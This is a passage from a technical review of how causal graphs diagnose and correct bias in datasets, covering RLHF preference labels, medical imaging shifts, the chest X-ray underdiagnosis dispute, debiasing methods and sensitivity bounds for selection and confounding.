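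Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. In one part, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers, and the labels mark the less harmful answer as preferred. The original data contain no judgements of helpfulness on the provocative prompts, so positivity fails. For their experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with artificial labels that other researchers had added for the missing combinations. They varied how often a prompt's type matched the judge's aim in training, then tested the models on prompts whose type did not match the aim.

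All three reward models used the judge's aim. The basic model received it as an extra input. The second had a shared representation of the text with a separate output for each aim. The third added to this design a training penalty for information in the representation that revealed the aim. The table shows accuracy on mismatched prompts.

| Matching prompts in training | Aim as an input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
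|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

At 90%, the penalty and separate outputs together added three points. At 100%, as in the original dataset, neither helped, because the models never saw the combinations they had to predict. Better data helped more than a better model, since the basic model with equal numbers of matching and mismatched prompts beat the most elaborate one at 90%. Developers rarely know a user's aim, so they would have to ask about it or infer it before applying these corrections. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to judges at random where possible, and collecting pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

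Recording each rater's aim would not remove an error that all the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a temporary state that raises raters' chance of preferring one answer over another from 50% to 53%. A reward model would learn this shift as a small difference in quality, and more ratings from people in the same state would strengthen the apparent evidence for that difference.

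### Selection in users' feedback

Developers can also collect feedback without asking for it, for example by recording which answers users copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. Users often copy good factual answers but rarely copy conversational replies, however much they enjoy them. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked will therefore undervalue conversational replies.

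Their method estimates the probability that the user likes each answer and the probability that the user is inclined to act. It uses these to divide uncopied answers into three groups: liked but not acted on, disliked by a user inclined to act, and disliked by a user not inclined to act. The researchers tested the method by simulating copying in three datasets with known preferences. Reward models that treated uncopied answers as disliked explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in those preferences. With the new method, these shares rose to 31%, 52% and 79%, respectively. The 79% fell to 65% when the researchers stopped the method from learning how the tendency to act varied between answers.

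The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it estimates the groups correctly, which records of copying cannot confirm. If users copy 20% of one type of answer, they may like 80% of those answers and copy a quarter of the ones they like, or like 40% and copy half. Both possibilities produce the same records, so the method must rely on the form of its models to choose between them. Asking a random sample of users to rate answers, including ones they did not copy, would provide the missing information.

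## What have causal graphs explained in image datasets?

Most causal graphs of image datasets describe medical scans. A model that is accurate on scans from one hospital is often less accurate on scans from another, which may be because the patients, the scanners or the people who labelled the scans differ. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, drew graphs that separate these causes and show which ones a developer can correct.

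Each graph has nodes for the image, the label and the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The label's position depends on how people produced it, so Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. Editing a brain scan could change the outline a radiologist draws around a tumour, so the arrows run anatomy → image → label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result. That result stands for the disease itself, which alters the anatomy and therefore the image, so the arrows run label → anatomy → image.

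Another node, D, shows whether a scan comes from the training data or from the setting where doctors use the model. An arrow from D to another node means the two settings produce that node's values differently. This gives five types of shift.

| Shift | What differs between the settings | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Anatomy, where the image causes the label | Older patients | Often none, or weighting if the model is too simple |
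| Annotation | The label people give to the same image | Trainees instead of senior radiologists | Relabelling |
| Prevalence | How common each label is, where the label causes the image | Equal numbers of sick and healthy patients in training | Weighting by class, or Bayes' rule |
| Manifestation | How a disease changes the anatomy | The same disease affects tissue differently | None without strong assumptions |
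| Acquisition | How the same anatomy appears in the image | A different scanner | Making the images more alike |

Population and prevalence shift correspond roughly to covariate and label shift, and the same corrections apply.

In one of Castro and colleagues' examples, radiologists outline brain tumours on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, and most of the patients are older. Hospitals then use the model with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners and patients of all ages. The graph needs an arrow from the domain variable D to the image, for acquisition shift, and another from D to the anatomy, for population shift. Developers can reduce acquisition shift by matching the resolution and brightness of the scans. The age difference may need no correction, as long as the training data include enough younger brains. But if radiologists at the new hospitals also follow a different rule for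 where a tumour ends, the graph also needs an arrow from D to the label, and no processing of the scans will reveal the new rule. Whichever shifts occur, the model learns to copy the radiologists' outlines, which may differ from the true edge of the tumour.

Outside medicine, Garcea, Morra and Lamberti (2021), in *On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets*, drew a causal graph for roadside cameras that detect wet roads. Annotators label each frame by eye, so the image causes the label, and they label a frame "dry" if a lorry hides the puddle. The camera's location affects both how often the road is wet and what the background looks like, so a model could learn to recognise rainy locations instead of water.

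### Selection by biopsy

Castro and colleagues treat selection separately from these shifts because, under selection, the training data come from the target population but cover only part of it. Their main example is a dataset of skin lesions with biopsy results. Doctors take a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so the dataset does not represent skin lesions in general.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 lesions look irregular, and 20% of the irregular lesions and 1% of the regular ones are melanomas. Doctors biopsy 90% of the irregular lesions and a random 10% of the others. Melanomas then make up 10.5% of the biopsied lesions but only 2.9% of all lesions. Because selection depends only on the inputs, here the lesions' appearance, the melanoma rates among biopsied irregular and regular lesions are still 20% and 1%, so a classifier can learn the correct probabilities.

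Now suppose doctors choose which regular-looking lesions to test by asking about family history. If 5% of the regular lesions in patients with a family history are melanomas, the classifier learns a rate of 5% for all regular lesions instead of 1%. Family history affects both melanoma and selection but isn't visible in the image, so the developer has to record it and apply the earlier correction with external data.

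Developers also select images, for example by discarding blurred scans. If they balance the classes too, as in some curated benchmarks, selection depends on both the image and the label, which can create a false association between them.

### Three sources of disparity between groups

A shift can also occur between groups of patients within one dataset. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) divide the content of a scan into signs of the disease and signs of the patient's group, such as age, sex or race. They call a dataset unbiased if the group signs do not help predict the label once the disease signs are known. An arrow from the group to the disease (prevalence disparity), to its visible signs (presentation disparity) or to the label (annotation disparity) can break this condition.

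| Disparity | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Access to skin clinics differs by race |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Some regions send patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software extracts labels less accurately from reports in one language |

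Selection can produce the same disparities. In the skin-clinic example, access to care is a selection node because only people who reach a clinic enter the dataset. Suppose 10% of suspicious lesions are cancerous in each of two racial groups. Everyone in the first group sees a dermatologist. In the second group, 80% of people with cancerous lesions see one, but only 20% of those with harmless lesions do. In the dataset, 10% of the first group's lesions are cancerous, compared with 31% of the second group's. Race and cancer both affect access, so looking only at clinic patients makes race appear to predict cancer.

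If one group's scans have fewer disease labels, the disease may be rarer in that group (a prevalence disparity), harder to see at the stage when doctors scan these patients (a presentation disparity), or just as common but missed more often. Resampling can correct a prevalence disparity, but when doctors have missed the disease, it only duplicates wrong labels, and the images need new ones. For an unwanted presentation disparity, Jones and colleagues doubt that any general remedy exists apart from collecting better data.

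The developer also has to decide whether to correct a disparity. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would remain in an unbiased setting. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, so a model that ignored age would make worse predictions for no good reason. The link between race and cancer in the clinic data would disappear if everyone had access to care. But the two links could look identical in a dataset of scans and labels.

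In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) point out that every way of measuring or reducing bias assumes some causal structure and assumes which differences are legitimate. A developer who chooses a fairness measure because it is popular still makes these assumptions. This reliance on assumptions is the "no fair lunch" problem, named after the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method is best for every task.

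### The chest X-ray dispute

A dispute over chest X-rays shows how hard it can be to identify the source of a disparity. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public datasets, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They measured how often the models labelled a patient "no finding" when the patient's record listed a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The models also labelled healthy patients in these groups as sick less often. The researchers concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, because random noise would have increased both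 kinds of error.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that population, prevalence and annotation shift between groups could all contribute to the underdiagnosis gap. In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, "no finding" applies to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the figures are 15%, 14% and 21%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single decision threshold for all patients, which can produce unequal error rates when prevalence differs.

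Consider a hypothetical set of correctly labelled scans that look clear, ambiguous or abnormal. Disease looks the same in two groups, but 7% of one group and 21% of the other are healthy. The model can tell the groups apart and gives correct probabilities.

| Appearance of scan | Share of healthy patients | Share of sick patients | Chance of being healthy, 7% group | Chance of being healthy, 21% group |
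|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 2% | 69% | 89% |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 10% | 18% | 44% |
| Abnormal | 10% | 88% | 1% | 3% |

If the model reports "no finding" whenever the chance of being healthy exceeds 30%, it reports "no finding" for ambiguous scans only in the 21% group. It therefore misses 12% of sick patients in that group, compared with 2% in the other. It also labels fewer of that group's healthy patients as sick, 10% compared with 40%. This matches the pattern in the study, although nobody in the example mislabelled a scan. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the underdiagnosis rates, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that this requires knowing each patient's group and could create large gaps in overdiagnosis.

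Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the test labels. The original study split each dataset at random, so any mistakes doctors made in the training labels would also appear in the test labels. Suppose a group has 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, but 100 of the sick patients are recorded as "no finding". A model that repeats this mistake would seem perfect on the test despite missing 20% of the sick patients, while a model that diagnoses everyone correctly would seem to overdiagnose 100 patients. But the study found less overdiagnosis in the underserved groups, so label errors of this kind cannot explain its result by themselves. They could make the measured underdiagnosis rate lower than the true one, though.

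The labels were also sometimes wrong because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. When researchers checked the software's "no finding" labels in CheXpert against radiologists' annotations, its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, was as low as 0.76.

The meaning of "no finding" varies between datasets. The label applies to 10.0% of images in CheXpert, 39.8% in MIMIC-CXR and 53.8% in a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the NIH dataset covers a different list of diseases and that different software produced its labels, so some of the gap is probably annotation shift rather than prevalence shift. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying.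 In this dataset, the models underdiagnosed men and patients over 80 most often, although the result for the older patients rests on very few images.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critique, published alongside the first. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both. Lee reports in *The Pathologist* that they agreed with several points, including those about prevalence shift, biased training data and automatic labels. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before doctors use such models.

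Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, resampled the test sets of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. This removed some of the disparities in model performance, so differences in age and disease rate explain part of them. The rest could come from how disease appears in each group, how the images were labelled, or the models themselves. Resampling can't distinguish these because it doesn't change any image or label.

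The two sides were partly answering different questions. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates even when prevalence differs, because a sick patient whom a model declares healthy may miss treatment whatever the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues asked why the rates differ, which a developer needs to know to choose a remedy. That question still applies to newer models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR differ by about 20 percentage points, and disease prevalence probably differs between these groups too.

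### Subgroup separability

A model can treat two groups differently only if it can tell them apart, from the image or from other inputs. Subgroup separability is how easily a classifier can identify a patient's group from the image alone. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) measured it for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, using the AUC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

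The scores ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in the chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR. Every attribute tested in chest X-rays scored above 0.9, including race. In photographs of skin lesions, sex scored 0.723 and skin type 0.891.

Separability matters because a model's prediction averages over the groups a patient might belong to:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) P(a | x)

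where a is the group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a certain kind of scan indicates disease 60% of the time in both. Doctors miss a quarter of the disease in group 1, so the labels say 45% for that group and 60% for group 0. If the scan reveals the group, the model learns both figures. With a threshold of 50%, it then misses these patients in group 1 and detects them in group 0. If the scan reveals nothing about the group, the model learns 52.5% for everyone and still detects the disease in both groups.

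Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them against the original labels. Where the separability of the groups was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The original labels may also contain errors, so the experiment measures the effect of the added errors, not the total bias.

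Low separability gives only limited protection. If doctors missed half of the disease in group 1, the model in the example would learn an average of 45% and miss such patients in both groups. Accuracy would fall equally in both, so a fairness measure that compares groups would show no problem.

The researchers also found that models trained on the altered labels stored more information about the patient's group when the images contained more of it, but this association was not significant in models trained on the original labels. A model may not use the information it stores, however. Glocker and colleagues point out that two tasks can share the same internal features but weight them differently, so a model's disease predictions might not depend on race even if race can be predicted from its features.

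### When does removing group information help?

Fair representation learning trains a model to discard anything that reveals a patient's group while keeping as much other information as possible. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that this cannot improve predictions when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The proof considers two properties that a developer would want:

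1. The method is effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used. An ideal ordinary model uses such information only if it helps to predict the training labels.
2. The method is harmless if the removed information would not have helped to predict the test labels.

If the training and test data have the same distribution, the same information cannot both help and not help, so the method cannot be effective without doing harm. This explains why earlier comparisons on such data found no consistent benefit. One could still use the method to make predictions independent of group, with some loss of accuracy, if that independence is itself the goal.

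Removing group information could still help if the training data are biased and the test data are not. To check this, the researchers added each of the three disparities to five medical datasets by dropping patients, corrupting images or changing labels, then tested on unaltered data. Across 660 training runs, the method improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group mainly when the disparity was in presentation and the groups were highly separable. It gave little benefit for prevalence or annotation disparities. When separability was low, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because the signs of group and disease were hard to separate.

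These results differ from what Jones and colleagues expected in *No Fair Lunch*, where they suggested this kind of method for prevalence disparities and were pessimistic about presentation disparities. One reason may be that the disparity in these experiments was an artificial corruption of the image, which could be easier for a model to isolate than a real difference in how a disease looks.

### Collider bias in photographs

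An early attempt to remove collider bias from an image classifier began with pets. People often photograph dogs outdoors on walks and cats indoors on sofas, although both animals spend time in both places. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, represent this with the graph

animal → photograph taken ← background

where the animal also determines the label, and both the animal and the background affect the image. Every picture in the dataset is one that somebody chose to take, so the dataset is conditioned on a collider. Animal and background become associated, and a classifier can learn to recognise grass instead of dogs.

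Darlow and colleagues argue that neural networks are prone to this mistake because training favors signals that are easy to learn. To demonstrate this, they marked the correct answer on each image of a handwritten digit with a single pixel in the top row. At first, the rest of the image had more influence on learning, but the marked pixels dominated after 230 training steps. The trained network did no better than chance on images without a useful mark.

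Their method uses this preference to find and remove the misleading signal:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short code and to reconstruct the image from it.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from the code. The method assumes that it will rely on the easy, misleading signal.
3. An algorithm changes each code in small steps until the simple classifier becomes unsure of the label.
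4. The autoencoder turns the altered codes back into images, and a stronger classifier trains on these with the original labels.

For handwritten digits, the altered images keep their shapes, but their colour no longer matches the label. Darlow and colleagues tested the method on digits with coloured backgrounds, on coloured digits, and on small photographs with a different corruption for each class, such as snow or fog. The misleading signal matched the label in every training image but not in the test images.

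| Test | Ordinary training | Latent adversarial debiasing | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured background | 0.0% | 98.8% | 22.7% |
| Coloured digit | 0.0% | 98.9% | 63.4% |
| Corrupted photographs | 12.2% | 39.9% | 31.7% |

The new method beat earlier methods by about 76, 35 and 8 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier methods need some training images without the misleading signal, and here only 0.1% to 0.5% of the images lacked it. With 5%, one earlier method reached 60% on the corrupted photographs, above the new method's 39.9%. The scores of zero are also odd, since a classifier that relies only on colour should be right about 10% of the time if the test colours are random. On white digits against a black background, the new method scored 95% and 98%, while ordinary training scored about 10%.

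When colour and shape match perfectly in training, nothing in the data shows which one defines the label. The method assumes that the easier signal is the misleading one. If the task were to recognise colours, it would remove the correct signal. The researchers also added the colours and corruptions directly rather than through selection, so the benchmarks show what the method can do with a perfect false association, but not how well it handles the partial associations that people create by choosing what to photograph.

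Other debiasing methods also did well on coloured digits but worse on more complex images. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* contrasts those successes with a failure on CIFAR-S, a set of small photographs in which being in colour or greyscale is associated with the class. Jones and colleagues suggest that removing colour also changes how the objects look, creating a presentation disparity. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker report that MEDFAIR, a large comparison in medical imaging, found no debiasing method that consistently did better than ordinary training.

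More recent methods try to learn causal features that remain useful across hospitals and scanners. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 82 studies of this approach in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* and concluded that it is still largely unverified whether such models learn causes or only stable correlations. Most of the studies measure accuracy, which cannot distinguish the two, because a stable correlation predicts just as well as a cause until something changes the correlation.

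## How can one tell which bias a dataset has?

Disputes like the one over chest X-rays are hard to settle because several causal graphs can produce the same figures. In the example of the two forums, 170 (34%) of the 500 comments that mention an identity group are labelled toxic, compared with 80 (16%) of the 500 others. If the dataset doesn't record the forum, these counts fit at least three graphs in which mentioning a group doesn't make a comment toxic.

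The gap could come from confounding by forum, as before, or from selection. Suppose 16% of comments are toxic in both groups, but harmless comments with a mention enter the dataset at 0.37 times the rate of toxic ones. Then 34% of the collected comments with a mention will be toxic. Annotation errors could also produce the gap. If 80 comments in each group are actually toxic, and annotators wrongly mark 90 of the 420 harmless comments with a mention (21%) as toxic, the dataset will again have 170 comments labeled toxic with a mention and 80 without.

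Each graph has its own remedy. Adjusting for the forum removes the confounding. Weighting each harmless comment that contains a mention by 1/0.37 ≈ 2.7 reverses the selection. Accurate relabelling corrects the annotators' mistakes. The table gives the toxicity rates of comments with and without a mention after each remedy. It assumes that the forum is unrelated to mentions and toxicity in the last two graphs.

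| Source of the gap | Adjust for forum | Count harmless mentions 2.7 times | Relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding: mention ← forum → toxicity | 25% and 25% | 16% and 16% | 34% and 16% |
| Selection: mention → S ← toxicity | 34% and 16% | 16% and 16% | 34% and 16% |
| Annotation error: mention → label ← toxicity | 34% and 16% | 16% and 16% | 16% and 16% |

The right remedies are on the diagonal. Two of the wrong remedies leave the gap visible, but weighting makes the rates equal under every graph, because 2.7 is the weight that equalizes them. If annotation error is the real source, 90 of the 170 comments marked toxic are still harmless after weighting, and a classifier will learn to flag comments like them. If confounding is the source, the weights hide that 34% of the platform's comments with a mention really are toxic. An analyst who also adjusts for the forum will find that mentions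 seem to reduce toxicity by 13 percentage points.

A classifier used on the same platform should predict 34% for a comment with a mention if the source is confounding, but 16% under the other two graphs.

Having more variables does not necessarily help to identify the bias. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) presents four datasets with a treatment X, an outcome Y and a third variable Z. Z is a collider in one dataset, a confounder in another, a mediator in the third and the middle of an M-structure in the fourth. In all four, the slope of Y on X is 1 and the correlation between X and Z is 0.7, and plots of X against Y do not clearly distinguish them. Adjusting for Z changes the slope to 0.55 for the collider, 0.50 for the confounder, 0 for the mediator and 0.88 for the M-structure. Only the confounder dataset needs this adjustment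 to estimate the total effect of X on Y.

### What can tell the graphs apart

The three graphs for the comments make different predictions about data that the original table leaves out.

| Check | Confounding | Selection | Annotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap within each forum | None | 18 points | 18 points |
| Share of the platform's comments that mention a group | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| "Toxic" comments with a mention that prove harmless on relabelling | None | None | 53% |
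| Gap in the toxicity of the preceding comment | 18 points | None | None |

The first check is whether mentions and toxicity are unrelated within each forum, as they must be if the forum is the only source of the gap. The analyst may be able to recover the forum from the comments' web addresses. If the gap remains within forums, something else is involved, which could be another confounder. If it disappears, the graph mention → forum → toxicity would also fit, but the analyst can reject that graph if people choose a forum before they write.

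Population figures from outside the dataset can reveal selection. The 68% figure is based on the assumption that collectors took all comments at the same rate, except for harmless ones with a mention. A keyword search may be enough to count mentions across the platform, because the count doesn't require toxicity labels. Finding a share of 50% would not rule out selection, because the platform's share would be 50% if the collectors also took comments without a mention at 0.47 times the rate of toxic comments with one.

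Records of how the data were collected can settle questions that no statistical test can. They include search terms, filter settings, sampling rates, instructions to annotators and the time of each measurement. If the records show that a developer drew comments at random, selection cannot have caused the gap. Timing also rules out some graphs, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues made versions of their four datasets with repeated measurements, and adjusting only for values of Z from before the treatment gave the correct total effect in three of them. In the fourth, the M-structure, the estimate was still 0.88 instead of 1.

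Relabelling a random sample is the most direct test for annotation error. Under the annotation graph, more than half of the "toxic" comments with a mention are harmless, so a random sample of ten of them would almost certainly include at least one mistake. The sample should also include comments marked harmless and comments without a mention, because annotators can err in either direction. The new annotators need a better standard than the original ones used, or they may make the same mistakes. A small experiment can isolate the effect of the mention. The researcher shows annotators harmless comments, with a mention included or left out at random, and compares how often they mark each version toxic.

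Annotation error can narrow a gap as well as widen it. If the true toxicity rates were 34% and 16%, and annotators wrongly marked 10% of the harmless comments in each group as toxic, the labeled rates would be 41% and 24%, a slightly smaller gap. Wijesuriya and colleagues note that measurement error generally causes bias, except when the treatment has no effect and the errors are independent and equally likely in all groups. Annotators can create a gap where none exists only if they treat the groups differently or if their errors in recording the mention are linked to their errors in recording toxicity.

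The last row of the table uses a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that shares the suspected source of bias. Mentioning a group in one comment cannot make an earlier comment toxic. If the preceding comment by another user is toxic more often when the current one mentions a group, the mention and the toxicity probably share a cause, such as the forum. The test would mislead if toxic comments provoke people to mention groups in their replies. It also cannot detect bias from annotators who react to the mention itself, because that bias does not affect the label of the earlier comment.

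### When selection leaves a trace

An analyst usually cannot detect selection from the selected data alone, as Bareinboim and colleagues showed with their two models that had identical data. Knowing something about the population beforehand can make it possible. In the earlier experiment where some users left after a warning, the platform assigned equal numbers to each group, but 900 users remained in the group without the warning and 600 in the group with it. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so the warning must have affected who stayed. If equal numbers had remained, selection would still have been possible, because different kinds of people could have left each group.

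In a few graphs, a pattern of independences reveals selection without such knowledge. Suppose documents have four unrelated qualities, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. A filter checks each neighbouring pair, and a document that has neither quality in a pair is half as likely to pass that check as one that has at least one of them. In the filtered dataset, neighbouring qualities are associated, whatever else the analyst holds fixed, but opposite qualities, such as A and C, are independent given the other two.

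Unless effects cancel exactly, no causal graph without selection can produce this pattern, even with hidden common causes. Fixing B helps to separate A from C, so B cannot be a collider between them and must have an arrow to at least one of them. The same reasoning applies to the other three qualities, so each needs its own outgoing arrow. The ring has only four connections, so these arrows would form a loop, which a causal graph does not allow. Real filters rarely have such a neat structure, and the test needs enough data to distinguish independence from a weak association, so failing to find the pattern is no evidence that a dataset is free of selection.

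### A procedure for diagnosing bias

The checks are most useful in an order that starts with the question and leaves calculation until late.

1. State the target population, and decide whether the aim is to estimate an effect or to predict.
2. Write down, in order of time, how each unit entered the dataset and how its values were recorded. Include filtering, class balancing, drop-out and annotation.
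3. Draw the graph with the selection variable S, and give the true outcome and the recorded label separate nodes. If an arrow is in doubt, draw a rival graph.
4. Find a prediction on which the rival graphs differ, and check the cheapest one first. Relabel a random sample whenever people or software judged the outcome.
5. Use d-separation to choose variables for adjustment and to see which outside data the analysis needs.
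6. Correct the labels, then the selection, then the confounding.
7. If more than one graph survives, report the result under each.

The order in the sixth step follows *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020), which describes biases as layers to peel off in the reverse of the order in which they occurred. Confounding usually exists in the population before anyone collects data, and annotators usually label comments that somebody has already selected. If a filter used the annotators' labels, the first two corrections would swap places.

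The next table summarises the remedies for estimating the effect of X on Y. In the last row, Y* is the recorded label and Y is the true outcome.

| Bias | Graph | Condition on | Leave alone | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | X ← Z → Y | Z, or another variable that blocks the path | Mediators and colliders | Z, if the dataset lacks it |
| Collider bias | X → C ← Y | Nothing | C and its consequences | Nothing |
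| M-bias | X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y | Nothing | Z | U₁ or U₂, if Z is also a confounder |
| Selection on the outcome | X → Y → S | Nothing | Other consequences of Y | The overall rate of Y, unless an odds ratio is enough |
| Selection on treatment and outcome | X → S ← Y | Nothing | Other common effects of X and Y | Selection rates for each combination of X and Y |
| Selection through another cause of Y | X → S ← U → Y | U | Other common effects of X and U | U in the target population |
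| Selection that changes the size of the effect | X → Y ← M → S | M | Consequences of Y | M in the target population |
| Annotation error | X → Y* ← Y | Nothing | Y* as a control variable | Y in a random sample at each value of X and Y* |

### How strong would the selection have to be?

If nobody can measure what drove selection, an analyst can still calculate how much it could matter. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, consider an unmeasured factor U, such as a user's temper, that is related to both selection and the outcome. The analyst supplies two ratios for each group:

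- a is the risk of the outcome at the worst level of U divided by the risk at the best level.
- b measures how unevenly U is distributed between selected and unselected units. In the treated group, it is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among the selected. In the untreated group, it is the largest factor by which any level is more common among the unselected.

With the subscripts 1 for treated and 0 for untreated, selection can inflate the risk ratio by at most

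[a₁b₁ / (a₁ + b₁ − 1)] × [a₀b₀ / (a₀ + b₀ − 1)]

In the dataset of comments, the risk ratio is 34/16 = 2.13. Suppose that, in both groups, quick-tempered users are at most twice as likely to write something toxic, and b is at most 1.5. Each bracket is then 2 × 1.5 / 2.5 = 1.2, and their product is 1.44. The true ratio is at least 2.13/1.44 = 1.48, so this amount of selection cannot explain the whole association. If all four ratios were equal, each would have to be at least 2.27 to explain it all.

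Smith and VanderWeele apply the method to a Brazilian study of Zika infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, and access to medical care might have affected both these outcomes and microcephaly. However, the odds ratio between Zika and microcephaly was 73.1, and all four ratios would have to reach 16.6 for selection bias to explain the whole association. Associations that strong are rare in epidemiology. In a study of heart patients, by contrast, obesity seemed to protect against death with a risk ratio of only 1.5. An unmeasured variable could explain that result if it multiplied the risk of death by 2.37 and its frequency differed by the same ratio between obese and other patients.

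The bound requires selection to be independent of the outcome given the treatment and U. If collectors chose comments for their toxicity, as in the selection graph above, neither temper nor any other factor except toxicity itself would satisfy this condition, so the analyst would need the collection rates. The bound also describes the worst case, so the actual bias may be much smaller.

Real datasets often result from several inclusion rules. Zetterstrom and Waernbaum (2022), in *Selection bias and multiple inclusion criteria in observational studies*, show that an additional rule can raise or lower the bound. They also derive bounds from the observed data alone, with no guesses about U, by letting the missing units take any possible values. If the dataset contained 80% of comments in each group, true toxicity could be anywhere from 27% to 47% with a mention and from 13% to 33% without one,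 so even the direction of the difference would be uncertain. The observed-data bounds can be narrower or wider than Smith and VanderWeele's. The R package *SelectionBias* (2023) computes Smith and VanderWeele's bounds and newer sharp bounds that use the same ratios.

### Several biases at once

Two biases can together explain a whole result even when neither explains it alone. Suppose a dataset's toxicity rate is 34% for comments with a mention and 16% for the others. Suppose also that annotators wrongly mark 10% of harmless comments with a mention as toxic, and that harmless comments with a mention enter the dataset at 0.52 times the rate of toxic ones. Correcting only the labels lowers the 34% to 27%, and correcting only the selection lowers it to 21%, so either correction alone leaves a gap. Correcting the labels and then the selection gives 16%, which closes the gap. Reversing the order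 gives 12.5%, which wrongly suggests that mentions reduce toxicity.

Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele extend the bound to such cases by multiplying separate factors for annotation error, selection and confounding. In a study from Zimbabwe, children infected with HIV before birth had 6.75 times the odds of being severely underweight for their length at age two (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 16.31). Under plausible guesses about food insecurity and family circumstances, selection and confounding could inflate this ratio by a factor of at most 2.27. Dividing the lower confidence limit by 2.27 gives 1.23, so an increased risk remains even in the worst case under those guesses.

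Wijesuriya and colleagues' 2025 roadmap produces a corrected estimate instead of a worst case. The analyst first describes an ideal randomised trial with a representative sample, no drop-out and no measurement error, then compares the real study with it, feature by feature, to produce a list of assumptions. Next, the analyst draws a second graph in which the doubtful assumptions fail, and corrects for all those failures together. To do this, the analyst fills in plausible true values for unmeasured or badly measured variables, weights each unit by the inverse of its chance of inclusion, and fits the regression. Repeating these steps with many plausible settings shows how uncertain the result is.

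In their study of breastfeeding and asthma, the second graph added errors in parents' reports and an unmeasured confounder, high blood pressure in pregnancy. The joint correction suggested only a slightly stronger protective effect than the original analysis. It made a much larger difference in simulations based on the study, where it reduced the relative bias from 51% to 5%. Correcting a single bias usually left a relative bias between 47% and 56%, and correcting only the asthma reports produced an error more than five times the size of the true effect. However, the researchers gave the method the correct strengths of the biases, which an analyst with real data has to take from other studies or from experts.

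For a dataset of comments, relabelling a few hundred examples and finding the sampling rates would replace several of these guesses with measurements. This is usually a better first step than a more elaborate sensitivity analysis.

### Can language models find the bias?

Researchers have tested language models on many of the steps in this diagnosis. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models on tasks that included explaining away, choosing a back-door adjustment set and collider bias. More recent tests suggest that models reason fairly well about a collider once someone has described it, but have trouble finding one in data.

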